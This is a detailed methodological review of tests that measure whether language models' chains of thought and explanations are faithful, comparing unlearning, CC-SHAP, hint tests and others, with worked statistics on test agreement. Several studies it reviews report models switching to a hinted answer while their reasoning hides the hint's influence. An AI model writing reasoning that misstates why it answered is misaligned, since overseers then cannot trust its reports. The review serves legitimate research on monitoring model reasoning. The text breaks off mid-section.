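Tutek and colleagues alter the model. They object that deleting a fact from a chain of thought does not delete it from the model, which may fill the gap with what it learned in training. Their test therefore tries to erase the fact from the parameters:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question once with a chain of thought and once without. If the two answers differ, the researchers drop the question.
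2. They split the chain into sentences.
3. For each sentence, they briefly retrain a fresh copy of the model so that the sentence becomes less probable and unrelated text stays about as probable as before.
4. Each altered copy answers the question without a chain.

The chain passes if at least one altered copy gives a different answer. A graded score records how much probability the original answer loses after each erasure, which shows which sentences mattered most. To check that the erasure is precise, the researchers test whether the erased sentence became less probable, whether the model gives the same answers to 20 other questions from the same dataset, and whether it still does as well on a general exam.

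A faithful chain can fail this test if the retraining missed the place where the model stores the fact, or if the model had another valid way to reach the answer. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat the share of chains that pass as a lower bound on the share that are faithful.

The share of chains that pass is a lower bound only if the passes are genuine. Suppose a chain reads "Lyon is in France. France uses the euro." Erasing the first sentence may also damage other things the model has learned about Lyon, including whatever it actually used to answer, so the chain could pass even if the model didn't use that sentence. Across four models and four datasets, an average of about 97% of the answers to other questions stayed the same after an erasure. If accidental changes are independent, there is about a 14% chance that erasing the sentences of a five-sentence chain, one at a time, changes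 a given unrelated answer at least once. Between 22% and 71% of chains passed, so accidents probably explain a minority of the passes, but not a negligible one. The share explained by accidents could be smaller than this estimate, because some of the other questions depended on the erased facts, or larger, because damage is more likely close to the erased fact.

Tutek and colleagues also found that the more strongly they erased sentences, the more often the answers changed, with a correlation of 0.935. They take this as a sign that the chains are generally faithful. But stronger retraining should also do more accidental damage, so we would expect a positive correlation even if many chains were unfaithful. Chains can also pass wrongly because the test requires only one sentence whose erasure changes the answer, even in a chain of ten.

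### Comparing influences with CC-SHAP

CC-SHAP, a measure by Parcalabescu and Frank, compares how strongly each part of the input influenced the model's answer with how strongly it influenced the explanation. It works for chains of thought and for explanations written after the answer.

The first step is to compute Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a total fairly among its contributors. Here the contributors are the N tokens of the input (words or pieces of words), and the total is the probability that the model gives to a particular output token. Write val(S) for that probability when the model sees only the subset S of the input. The Shapley value of token j is the average change in probability from revealing j, taken over every order in which the tokens could appear:

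φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ val(S ∪ {j}) − val(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S that does not contain j. Suppose an application has only two parts, a postcode and an income, and the probability of "refuse" is 0.2 with neither visible, 0.7 with only the postcode, 0.3 with only the income and 0.9 with both. Revealing the postcode adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.55. Revealing the income adds 0.1 or 0.2, so its value is 0.15. The two values add up to 0.70, the total rise from 0.2 to 0.9. An input of 20 tokens has more than a million subsets, so Parcalabescu and Frank estimate the values from a random sample of 41.

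The second step divides each value by the sum of the absolute values, r_j = φ_j / Σ|φ_i|, so that influences on different outputs can be compared. The ratios for tokens that lowered the probability stay negative. In the example, the ratios are about 0.79 and 0.21.

Each output token in an explanation has its own set of ratios, so the third step averages the ratios across tokens. Suppose the input has three parts (postcode, income and employment) and the explanation has two tokens. If the tokens' ratios are (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) and (0, 0.2, 0.8), the average is (0.1, 0.3, 0.6).

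The last step compares this average with the ratios for the answer by taking the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if the influences have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. If the ratios for the answer are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), then:

CC-SHAP = (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6) / (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.21 / 0.46 ≈ 0.46

The denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths, which are equal in this example. The postcode mattered most for the refusal, while employment mattered most for the explanation. The score has no natural pass mark, but Parcalabescu and Frank highlight averages of 0.10 or more as high and −0.10 or less as low.

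CC-SHAP does not take the meaning of an explanation into account, so a false explanation can score well. For example, "Her postcode played no part in this decision" could depend on the postcode as strongly as the refusal did. A correct explanation can also score badly. "Her income and job are fine, but her postcode counts against her" may correctly identify the reason for the refusal, but the model needs all three entries to write it, so their influence on the explanation may be much more even than their influence on the answer.

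Parcalabescu and Frank consider it an advantage that their measure needs no specially edited inputs. But calculating the Shapley values requires running the model on inputs with tokens hidden, so the measure still depends on unnatural inputs.

### Do the tests measure only self-consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that none of the tests they examined, including their own, measures faithfulness. The tests compare a model's outputs with one another or, in the case of CC-SHAP, the influences on those outputs. They don't compare an explanation with the process behind the answer, so they measure self-consistency, which Parcalabescu and Frank call "a necessary, but not sufficient test for faithfulness".

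Self-consistency is not sufficient for faithfulness. For example, a language model might reject applicants because of their postcode but always write letters that cite income. If a tester inserts random adjectives into the applications and the decisions do not change, every letter passes. A different edit might expose the model, so Parcalabescu and Frank regard any verdict of "faithful" as provisional. Their deeper worry is that one part of a model might produce its answers and another part its explanations. Training could make the two agree in every case anyone tests, even if the explanations had no connection with the process that produced the answers.

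Complete self-consistency would be enough to confirm an explanation's claims about what a model decides, but not its claims about how the model reaches those decisions. Imagine two models that make the same decision on every possible loan application. One adds up points, and the other looks up the decision in a table. "She would have got the loan in the neighbouring postcode" is true of both, and running either model on her application with the postcode changed would prove it. "Her postcode lowered her score by 25 points" is true only of the first model, and comparing outputs couldn't show that because the two models' outputs are identical.

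Madsen and colleagues use self-consistency checks for claims of the first kind. In their main example, a model rejects a job candidate and then has to edit her résumé so that it would accept her. It changes her biology degree to one in computer science and, in a new session, accepts the edited résumé. If the explanation claims only that this edit would change the answer, the check tests that claim directly and is sufficient, apart from random variation. The check doesn't establish that the biology degree was the reason for the rejection, because other edits might have worked as well.

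The claim that self-consistency is necessary is harder to defend. Each test in this section can fail a faithful explanation, so a faithful explanation doesn't need to pass them all. Those failures could be defects of the particular tests, but self-consistency itself may not be necessary either. Suppose a model that answers with some randomness approves an applicant on one run because of her income, and refuses her on the next because of her debts. Its outputs contradict each other, yet each explanation may be accurate for its own run. Parcalabescu and Frank themselves say that a model could use the same parameters when it gives contradictory answers.

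The claim holds in a narrower form. If an explanation implies that the model will behave a certain way on some input, and it doesn't, the explanation is false in that respect. But many of the tests also require things that an accurate explanation need not imply. Early answering requires the answer to depend on the rest of the chain of thought, and CC-SHAP requires the explanation to draw on the input in the same proportions as the answer.

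Tutek and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They say that corrupting the text of a chain of thought measures "contextual faithfulness", which is whether the answer follows from the text. Unlearning is supposed to measure "parametric faithfulness", which is whether the text matches what is in the model's parameters. This answers part of the criticism, because unlearning intervenes inside the model. If the answer changes, that is evidence that the model depended on something near the erased fact, which rewording a prompt could not show.

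However, the test still relies on comparing the model's outputs before and after the erasure. This can show that the model needed a fact, but not that it used the fact in the way the chain describes. The altered copy also answers without a chain, whereas the model produced the original explanation and answer together. Tutek and colleagues keep only the questions where the model gives the same answer with and without a chain, and infer that it reasoned in the same way both times. A match on a multiple-choice question is weak evidence for that, and Ju and colleagues' experiments showed that a model can reach the same answer in different ways. Unlearning therefore gets closer to the model's process than the other tests, but the criticism still partly applies.

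After a successful erasure, they also had the altered model write a new chain of thought. They did this only for cases in which the altered model already gave a new answer both with and without a chain. In 67% to 94% of these cases, another language model judged that the new chain supported a different answer from the original one. They take this as confirmation that the erased sentence was part of faithful reasoning, but a model that has changed its answer will usually write a chain to match.

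### When the biasing cues stop working

Researchers can use the biasing-feature test to judge an explanation only when the cue changes the model's answer. If a cue does this on 300 questions out of 1,000, they have 300 chains of thought to judge, but if a newer model follows it on only three, they have just three. In a forum post about their paper, Mayne and colleagues call this the "vanishing signal problem". They say that recent frontier models no longer follow the cues as older ones did, and that Anthropic retired the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

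Anthropic's own documents largely confirm this. The system card for Claude Opus 4, the report released with the model, has a section on reasoning faithfulness with clues. According to a passage quoted in *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, the model used the clues much less often than its predecessors, and in some settings "essentially not at all". The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (October 2025) states that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". It explains that the best earlier ones relied on subtle misbehaviour that recent models no longer regularly show. The card cites the hint-based tests by Chen and colleagues (2025) as its example, though it does not use the word "retired".

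Anthropic may have given up on the test too early. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* calls the statement in the system cards a mistake, and credits Fabien Roger, an Anthropic researcher, with pointing it out. In its experiments, all 30 models still followed some hints, though less often when the hint was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never followed a user's incorrect suggestion. But on 24% of the eligible questions, it followed a square placed beside a wrong option, after ten examples in which the square marked the right one. Fake grading code that revealed a wrong answer had the strongest effect of the six hints. An automated research system ran most of this work, and the post gives about an 85% chance that all its basic conclusions are accurate.

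The user's suggestion has nearly stopped working as a cue on this model, but other cues still produce enough cases to judge. Correct hints count only when the model would otherwise have got the question wrong, so more accurate models produce fewer cases. On one set of questions, most models had between 14 and 63 such cases.

The surviving cases may also be unrepresentative. All 30 models were more likely to mention and use a hint in their reasoning when it was wrong than when it was right, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. The scores also depended on which language model judged the reasoning. Claude 3 Opus rated the same transcripts as far less faithful than Claude Opus 4.8 did, and without ground truth it was unclear which was right. A newer model might therefore score higher than an older one because different hints still work on it, or because a different model judged its reasoning.

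## What happened when the tests were run on the same models and data?

To find out how two faithfulness tests differ, researchers have to run both on the same model and the same data. Suppose one team reports that 40% of a model's explanations are faithful, and another team reports 80% using a different model, different data and a different test. The second team's model may explain itself more faithfully, its questions may be easier to explain, or its test may be more lenient. Parcalabescu and Frank add that using the same model and data matters more when there is no ground truth, because nobody can check each test separately against the right verdicts.

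The three papers that introduced the tests have no dataset in common and, as far as an outsider can tell, no model either, so their results can't be used to compare the tests on the same models and data. Atanasova and colleagues tried counterfactual edits and reconstructed inputs on T5-base, a small model they had fine-tuned, using datasets about logical inference and common sense. Turpin and colleagues tried biasing features on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, using 13 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. Lanham and colleagues corrupted chains of thought from an unnamed 175-billion-parameter model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They did not release their code, so other teams could not simply run it on their own models.

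### Eleven models and five tasks

Parcalabescu and Frank built the Comparative Consistency Bank, a set of results from many tests run on the same models and questions. It covers 11 open models: GPT-2, plus base and chat versions of LLaMA 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Falcon (7 and 40 billion). A base model is trained only to continue text, and a chat model is then trained further to follow instructions.

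Each model answered 100 questions from each of five tasks. In e-SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In ComVE, it picks the statement that goes against common sense. The other three tasks come from BIG-Bench Hard and involve interpreting ambiguous pronouns, judging causes, and putting five objects in order.

The paper claims eight existing tests but names only seven: counterfactual edits, reconstructed inputs, biasing features, and Lanham and colleagues' four ways of corrupting a chain of thought. The total reaches eight only if it includes CC-SHAP, which the paper introduces. The paper reports results for reconstructed inputs only on ComVE, so the comparison on the other four tasks covers six existing tests and CC-SHAP.

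The paper's main example of disagreement is the base version of LLaMA 2-7b on e-SNLI:

| Test | What it judges | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edits | Explanation written after the answer | 65% |
| Adding mistakes | Chain of thought | 58% |
| Filler tokens | Chain of thought | 57% |
| Early answering | Chain of thought | 53% |
| Paraphrasing | Chain of thought | 47% |
| Biasing features | Chain of thought | 1% |

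The scores that range from 1% to 65% are for more than one kind of explanation. The counterfactual edits test measures the faithfulness of text written after the answer, and a model could be more faithful in that text than in its chains of thought. But the scores for chains of thought alone range from 1% to 58%. Almost all of that range comes from the biasing features test, since the scores on the other four tests are within 11 percentage points of one another.

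This model also did worse than random guessing, which would get 33% of the questions right. It got 23% right without a chain of thought and 32% with one. Five of the 11 models scored below chance on e-SNLI when they answered directly. A model that is guessing may change its answer after almost any edit, so these results may not apply to models that can do the task. All 11 models also date from 2023 or earlier.

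The comparison is cleaner on ComVE, where two of the tests judge the same kind of explanation. On counterfactual edits, the base version of Falcon-7b passed 22% of the time and the chat version 23%. On reconstructed inputs, the base version passed 95% of the time and the chat version never passed. A researcher who used only the second test would conclude that chat training had made the model's explanations unfaithful, but the first test alone would suggest that the two versions were equally faithful.

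### Tests that gave similar scores

Some of the tests agree much better than this. Early answering cuts a chain of thought short, and adding mistakes inserts an error into it. The average scores for these two tests differ by at most 10 percentage points in 49 of the 55 combinations of model and task.

This agreement may have little to do with faithfulness. A chain passes either test if the answer changes, so a model whose answers change easily will do well on both. Paraphrasing can help check this, because it should ideally reword the chain without changing its meaning. If models were following their reasoning, an inserted error should change the answer much more often than a paraphrase. Yet in 51 of the 55 combinations, the two kinds of edit changed the answer at similar rates, within 15 percentage points of each other. For LLaMA 2-7b on ambiguous pronouns, both edits changed 49% of the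 answers.

These averages suggest that the content of an edit often made little difference. Chance is one likely reason. After either edit, the model generates the rest of the chain again with some randomness, so it could reach a new answer even without an edit. The averages do not rule out that errors and rewordings changed the answers to different questions, with the errors working as intended. Checking this would require the verdicts on individual explanations.

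### Chat models, model size and CC-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank report that chat models generally score higher than base models. Five pairs of models on five tasks give 25 comparisons for most tests, and their tables support the claim for some tests more than others:

| Test | Comparisons in which the chat model scored higher |
|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, explanations after the answer | 22 of 25 |
| Biasing features | 20 of 25 |
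| Counterfactual edits | 18 of 25 |
| CC-SHAP, chains of thought | 17 of 25 |
| Early answering | 17 of 25 |
| Filler tokens | 17 of 25 |
| Adding mistakes | 16 of 25 |
| Paraphrasing | 11 of 25 |
| Reconstructed inputs (ComVE only) | 1 of 5 |

Many of the differences are too small to mean much. With 100 questions per task, the standard error is about 5 points for a score near 50% and about 7 points for the difference between two such scores. If editing a chat model's chain of thought changes its answer more often, the model will score higher on early answering, filler tokens and adding mistakes, and lower on paraphrasing, which would explain the exception for paraphrasing. Chat models may depend more on what they write, or their answers may be less stable.

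The overall ranking also fits the claim poorly, because LLaMA 2-7b, a base model, had one of the highest average self-consistency scores across all tests and tasks. The researchers advise caution about this ranking because it combines such different tests.

The researchers found no trend with model size but say they cannot rule one out. A trend would have been hard to detect because only the LLaMA 2 and Falcon families include two sizes. All the 13-billion-parameter models are LLaMA 2 and all the 40-billion-parameter ones are Falcon, so a difference between those sizes could be a difference between families.

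CC-SHAP gives each explanation a number, so the researchers could correlate it with the other tests' pass or fail verdicts on the same explanations. CC-SHAP agreed most often with the counterfactual edits test. Their correlation was at least 0.10 in 23 of the 55 combinations of model and task, and −0.10 or lower in five. If the two tests were unrelated, we would expect about nine of each by chance, because each correlation comes from only 100 explanations. The link is therefore probably real but very weak, with an average correlation of about 0.07. The test that adds mistakes had the second-highest number of positive correlations and the highest number of negative ones. The researchers suggest that results are mixed because these tests depend on the quality of the edit and on whether the model understands it. They did not calculate correlations among the older tests.

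The researchers ran the tests three times on ComVE with seven of the models to see how much scores vary by chance. Scores on the existing tests varied considerably, because a model writes a different explanation each time and some tests look for particular words in it. CC-SHAP scores varied little, which the researchers explain by saying that each input word's influence stays almost the same even when the wording of the explanation changes. This makes CC-SHAP more reliable than the other tests, though not necessarily a better measure of faithfulness.

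### Disagreement outside chains of thought

Language models might be unusually hard to explain, since both their inputs and their explanations are free text. Tabular data is simpler because each case, such as a loan application, is a row with one value per column.

*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) describes Faithfulness Estimate, a faithfulness test for attributions. It alters each feature, records how much the prediction changes, and compares those changes with the attribution. The score runs from −1 to 1. In the loan case, where the postcode mattered far more than income, an attribution that ranked income first would score low.

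Different tests give different results even on the same models and data. Barr and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, compared faithfulness tests for attributions on tabular classification problems and found that the tests did not agree, which leaves users unsure how to choose the most faithful explanation. Free text is therefore not the only cause of the problem. The ranking of attribution methods also changed with the test for Hedström and colleagues' digit images and Ju and colleagues' sentence classifier.

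A more recent paper, *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026), looked at explanations that language models write after their answers. People sometimes put these explanations into a prompt as worked examples, a practice called in-context learning, hoping the model will do better on the next question. The paper studied whether faithful explanations help more. It used four models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-7B) and six datasets of 168 to 310 questions, and scored each model's explanations with two tests.

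One test adapts a self-consistency check by Madsen and colleagues. The model edits its explanation as little as possible to make it support a different answer. In a new session, the model gets the question with the edited explanation. The original explanation passes if the model gives the different answer.

The other test, LExT, comes from Shailya and colleagues (2025) and averages three scores:

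- The model writes questions based on the explanation and then judges whether the explanation answers them.
- The model rewrites the explanation to support another answer, and the researchers check whether its own answer changes.
- The model names the five words that mattered most. The researchers remove them and check whether the model recognises that it no longer has enough information.

The second of these scores and the self-consistency check gave opposite verdicts on 50% of explanations overall, about as often as two coin tosses would differ, even though the two tests are almost the same. The average was 48% on ECQA, a dataset of common-sense questions, and ranged from 46% to 53% on the other datasets. Mistral-7B had both the lowest rate of disagreement on any dataset, 36% on ECQA, and the highest, 67% on a set of maths problems.

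Part of this disagreement comes from the pass mark. LExT produces a score between 0 and 1 with no natural threshold, so Dhaini and colleagues passed explanations that scored at or above the 75th percentile for the same model and dataset. This cutoff should pass about a quarter of the explanations, however faithful they are. If the self-consistency check passed three quarters of the same explanations, the two tests would disagree on at least half of them.

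In practice, far more than a quarter of explanations passed LExT in some cases. On the maths problems, 63% of Mistral-7B's explanations passed LExT but failed the self-consistency check. Many explanations probably scored exactly the pass mark, so they all passed. A different pass mark could therefore have produced quite different rates of disagreement.

The tests may also disagree because they respond to different features of the task. On the maths problems, an average of 119 of the 129 disagreements across the four models were explanations that passed LExT but failed the self-consistency check. A model can fail that check by redoing the calculation instead of using the edited explanation. Dhaini and colleagues report that, within each dataset, the tests disagreed in the same direction for every model, but their table supports this for only three of the six datasets. On each of the other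 three, one model differs from the rest.

Both tests may reveal little about faithfulness. Most explanations will answer questions derived from them, and a model that always answers in line with the explanation it is given will always pass the self-consistency check. Also, when a model got a question wrong, the researchers had it write an explanation for the correct answer, to use as a worked example. Such an explanation argues for an answer the model did not give, so it cannot describe how the model reached its answer.

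The choice of test still had a large effect on accuracy. Mistral-7B's accuracy on the maths problems was 6 points lower with worked examples chosen by LExT score than with random examples, and 41 points lower with examples chosen by the self-consistency check.

### Retesting chains that fail the hint test

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava looked at disagreement over individual chains of thought. They gave models a hint that pointed to a different answer from the one the models had first chosen. The hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, a piece of metadata containing the answer, or black squares that marked the answer in the examples and the question. When the three smaller models switched to the hinted answer, at least 80% of their chains in every setting failed because they did not acknowledge the hint's influence.

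The researchers then retested the chains that had failed. They used filler tokens on five models and unlearning on the three smaller ones. Added up over all hints and datasets, their results are:

| Model | Failed the hint test | Of these, passed filler tokens | Of these, passed unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b | 4,570 | 1,108 of 4,570 (24%) | 809 of 3,155 (26%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 745 | 302 of 745 (41%) | 304 of 400 (76%) |
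| Llama-3-8B | 2,503 | 132 of 273 (48%) | 94 of 122 (77%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 890 | 32 of 890 (4%) | Not tested |
| Qwen-3-32B | 593 | 151 of 587 (26%) | Not tested |

The number of chains tested is sometimes smaller because unlearning requires the model to give the same answer with and without its chain, and because some chains were empty or broken. This affected Llama-3-8B most. The researchers could apply unlearning to only 5% of its failed chains.

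*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* emphasizes that chains that fail the hint test often pass other tests, and that for some models more than half do. The totals support this for unlearning on the two smaller Llama models. But they also show that the tests often agreed. About three quarters of the chains from gemma-3-4b and Qwen-3-32B that failed the hint test also failed the filler token test, as did 96% of those from Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model.

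A more serious problem is that the researchers retested only chains that had failed the hint test. If 76% of Llama-3.2-3B's chains pass unlearning whether or not they mention the hint, the hint test doesn't help predict the result of unlearning. If instead nearly every chain that mentions the hint passes unlearning, the two tests partly agree. Distinguishing these cases would require retesting the chains that passed the hint test. Llama-3.2-3B produced only 10 of those, but gemma-3-4b produced 340, enough for a useful comparison.

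Some chains were also wrongly counted as failures in the original results. A language model judged whether each chain acknowledged the hint, and the researchers compared its verdicts with their own on 100 chains. It was right 80% of the time, but it found only 31% of the chains that acknowledged the hint, and only 36% of the chains it picked out did. These figures imply that 16 of the 100 chains acknowledged the hint and that the judge found five of them, so a judge that always answered "no" would have been right 84% of the time.

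The effect on the comparison is smaller than you might expect from these figures. The judge failed 86 chains in this sample and was wrong about 11 of them. When the researchers repeated the analysis using only chains that contained none of the hint's words, the overall pattern stayed the same.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava attribute the disagreement to many chains being incomplete rather than unfaithful. A chain condenses a large computation into a few sentences, so it has to leave things out, possibly including the hint.

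For the first, they sampled 128 chains per question and estimated the probability that at least one of *k* chains would acknowledge the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this probability reached nearly 90% for gemma-3-4b with *k* at 16. They argue that sampling more chains would not raise the probability if the chains were really unfaithful.

But more attempts will help whenever a model acknowledges the hint some of the time. In the main experiment, gemma-3-4b acknowledged the professor in about 18% of the chains where it followed the hint. If each attempt had an independent 18% chance, at least one of 16 would succeed about 96% of the time. The researchers reply that random success should produce similar growth for every hint, yet extra attempts made little difference with the metadata and the black squares. However, gemma-3-4b almost never acknowledged those hints, and a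 very low success rate would also produce little growth. Even if a model acknowledges the hint in one chain, that does not make a chain from another run more faithful.

The second piece of evidence is stronger. The researchers separated the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the chain:

- direct effect = p(hinted answer | question with hint, original chain) − p(hinted answer | question, original chain)
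- indirect effect = p(hinted answer | question, chain written with hint) − p(hinted answer | question, original chain)

To measure the indirect effect, the researchers removed the hint from the question but kept the chain of thought the model had written after seeing it. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this chain made the hinted answer more likely for all three smaller models on all three datasets, even though it did not mention the hint. So the chains affected the answers rather than just being added to answers the models had already reached.

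This still does not show that the chains were accurate. In one example, the model took "electrical path" to mean a physical path that people must keep clear, which helped it argue for the hinted answer. If a model invents an argument to justify the professor's choice, the argument can make the model more likely to pick that choice, even though it isn't why the model began arguing for it.

### Which agreements recur?

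The hint test and the filler token test are the only pair that appears in more than one of these studies. In both studies, many cases that failed the hint test passed the filler token test. For LLaMA 2-7b on e-SNLI, Parcalabescu and Frank found pass rates of 57% on the filler token test and 1% on the hint test. Zaman and Srivastava found that, among chains that failed the hint test, between 24% and 48% of those from their smaller models passed the filler token test. The pattern has exceptions, such as Llama-3.3-70B, for which the figure was 4%. The two studies' results are not strictly comparable, because a chain passes the hint test in Parcalabescu and Frank's Comparative Consistency Bank if the answer does not change, while Zaman and Srivastava left such chains out.

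Early answering and adding mistakes agree more closely than any other pair of tests in the Comparative Consistency Bank, across five tasks and most of the 11 models. Lanham and colleagues had already run both tests on their own model, but the later comparisons did not include the pair. Of these comparisons, only the Comparative Consistency Bank reports that CC-SHAP is weakly linked to counterfactual edits and that chat models score higher than base models. The later studies of language models did not compare the two kinds of model, so they could not confirm that difference.

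## How should agreement between tests be measured?

Dhaini and colleagues' two tests disagreed about half the time, partly because of where the researchers set a pass mark. Parcalabescu and Frank's main example included tests that judged different kinds of explanation. A better design can avoid both problems. It has six steps:

1. Choose the models and the data, generate the explanations once, and give every test the same explanations.
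2. Write down what each test takes an explanation to claim about the model.
3. Repeat each test to find its reliability.
4. Decide whether to compare verdicts on single explanations, average scores for models, or rankings of models.
5. Work out how much agreement to expect by chance, and correct for it.
6. Check whether the tests also agree with something irrelevant, such as the accuracy of the answers or the length of the explanations.

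### The same explanations and a stated claim

A language model can word its explanation differently each time it answers, so researchers need to save each explanation and run every test on the saved text. Some tests, such as unlearning, cannot score every explanation. Researchers should therefore compare two tests on all the explanations that both can score, including any that failed the first test, and report how many they left out.

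Separate studies can get very different results for the same model. Chen and colleagues (2025) reported that DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, acknowledged hints 39% of the time. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, reported 94.8% with one classifier and 74.8% with another. The two studies also used different prompts and different versions of the model.

The second step matters because two tests can work perfectly and still disagree. For tests that alter the input, Shanklin and colleagues break the claim into three choices: which altered inputs the test compares with the original, which model responses count as evidence for the explanation, and how the test combines the results.

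Suppose an attribution for the rejected loan applicant doubles every number, giving −50 for her postcode and −6 for her income. A test that changes the highest-ranked entry and records the effect will give this attribution full marks, because the postcode still ranks first. Explanation infidelity, a test by Yeh and colleagues, uses the attribution to predict how much the model's score will change and penalizes the square of the error. Moving the applicant to the neighbouring postcode adds 25 points, but the attribution predicts 50, so the penalty is 25² = 625. Both results are correct, and they differ because the first test checks the order of the entries while the second checks their size.

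### How reliability limits agreement

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, applied the theory behind educational testing to automatic scores for generated text. In this theory, an observed score is the sum of a true score and a random error that averages out to zero over many runs. The true score is only what the test would settle on after many runs, so it need not be a correct measure of faithfulness. Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from variation in true scores:

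reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

Researchers can estimate a test's reliability by running it twice on the same explanations and correlating the two sets of scores. If the model writes new explanations for the second run, a low correlation might mean only that some of the new explanations were more faithful than the old ones.

Random error weakens the correlation between any two tests, A and B. If their errors are unrelated:

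correlation of A and B = correlation of their true scores × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Suppose two tests have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. Even if they measure exactly the same thing, we should expect them to correlate at no more than √(0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.55. An observed correlation of 0.45 is 82% of that maximum, so the true scores would correlate at about 0.82, which is much closer agreement than 0.45 might suggest.

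A correlation can exceed the maximum by chance in a small sample, or because the tests share errors, for example when both use the same language model as a judge.

Averaging several runs of each test raises the maximum possible correlation between them. Averaging four runs cuts the variance of the random error to a quarter, which raises the reliabilities to 0.80 and 0.86 and the maximum correlation to 0.83. This reduces only errors that change from run to run. A test with no randomness gives the same scores every time, but its results may still depend heavily on which questions the researchers chose. Xiao and colleagues therefore also check whether scores are consistent across different parts of a dataset. By convention, a reliability above 0.9 is good.

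### Reliability checks on image explanations

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, ran checks of this kind on attributions for images, which score each pixel's importance. They trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes, such as frogs and ships, and explained its output with four attribution methods. They added an edge detector, which traces outlines in a photograph without using the network at all. They then scored all five on 10,000 images with three faithfulness tests:

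- The highest-first test replaces pixels in order, starting with the ones the attribution ranks highest. The network's confidence should fall quickly.
- The lowest-first test starts at the other end, so the confidence should fall slowly.
- The correlation test replaces one pixel at a time and correlates the effects with the attribution's scores.

One check used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how consistently a test ranks the methods from one image to the next. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so it is 1 if the order never changes and 0 if the order is random. Researchers often treat an alpha below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest for any version of any test was 0.48. Without the edge detector, the highest was 0.37 and the lowest was 0.04.

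A low alpha means that the average ranking of methods is a poor guide to their ranking on the next image. The averages looked very precise because they came from so many images, even though scores varied widely from image to image. A low alpha does not prove that a test is full of error, because one method may really be more faithful on a photograph of a frog and another on a photograph of a ship. A good test would then rank the methods differently on the two images.

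The researchers also correlated the tests with one another across images. The correlation between the highest-first test and the correlation test ranged from 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the attribution method. Two versions of the highest-first test, one using an average colour as the replacement and the other using random colours, correlated at 0.57 to 0.77. These versions are almost the same test, so their correlation roughly indicates how reliable the highest-first test is. The highest-first test's unreliability alone cannot explain correlations as low as 0.00 to 0.34, but the correlation test may be much less reliable, since the researchers tried only 100 pixels per image.

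The lowest-first test ranked the edge detector as one of the two best methods. This counts against the test, because the edge detector uses no information about the network. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a network may well rely on edges. Tomsett and colleagues used one network and one dataset, and they present their results as an illustration of what can go wrong, not as a general finding. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) later adopted two of their checks, on the principle that a test must be reliable to be valid.

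### Single explanations, averages and rankings

Two tests can agree perfectly about models while agreeing about single explanations no more often than chance. Suppose each test scores 100 explanations from each of three models, and that within each model the two tests choose which explanations to pass independently of each other:

| Model | Passed by test 1 | Passed by test 2 | Same verdict from both |
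|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 68 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 80 | 80 | 68 |

The averages and rankings are identical, but the 68 agreements in the table for model A are the number expected by chance. Two unrelated tests that each pass 20% of 100 explanations would, on average, both pass 4 and both fail 64.

This could happen if both tests' scores depend on a property of the model, such as how easily its answers change, and not on the individual explanation. Something close to it could also happen if both tests measure each explanation's faithfulness with a lot of random error, because averaging over 100 explanations cancels most of the error.

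Whether to measure agreement on average scores or on single explanations depends on what the results are for. A bank choosing between two models can use averages, but an applicant who wants to know whether the explanation in her own letter is faithful needs a test that works on single explanations. Even two tests that give the same verdict on 95% of explanations can rank two models in opposite orders if the models' scores are only a couple of points apart.

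### Correcting for chance

Suppose two tests each pass 90% of explanations. If they were unrelated, both would pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them and both would fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement exceeds this, as a share of the most it could exceed it by:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

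If each test fails 100 of 1,000 explanations and the tests agree 84% of the time, kappa is 0.02/0.18, or about 0.11, because chance alone would produce 82% agreement. The tests share only 20 failures, where chance would give 10. With just 100 explanations and the same rates, they would share two failures instead of one, which is almost no evidence that they agree more than chance would predict. If each test had passed half the explanations, the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68.

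Kappa can mislead if researchers pool results from different models. In the table above, kappa is 0 for each of the three models. If we pool all 300 explanations, half pass each test, so we would expect 50% agreement by chance. The tests actually agree on 186 explanations (62%), which gives a kappa of 0.24. This increase in kappa comes entirely from differences between the models. Researchers who want to know whether the tests agree on individual explanations should therefore calculate kappa separately for each model and dataset.

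### Three classifiers and 10,276 reasoning traces

Young gave 12 open models, with between 7 billion and a trillion parameters, 498 multiple-choice questions and added five kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. Three classifiers then judged whether the reasoning trace acknowledged the hint, which Young counts as faithful:

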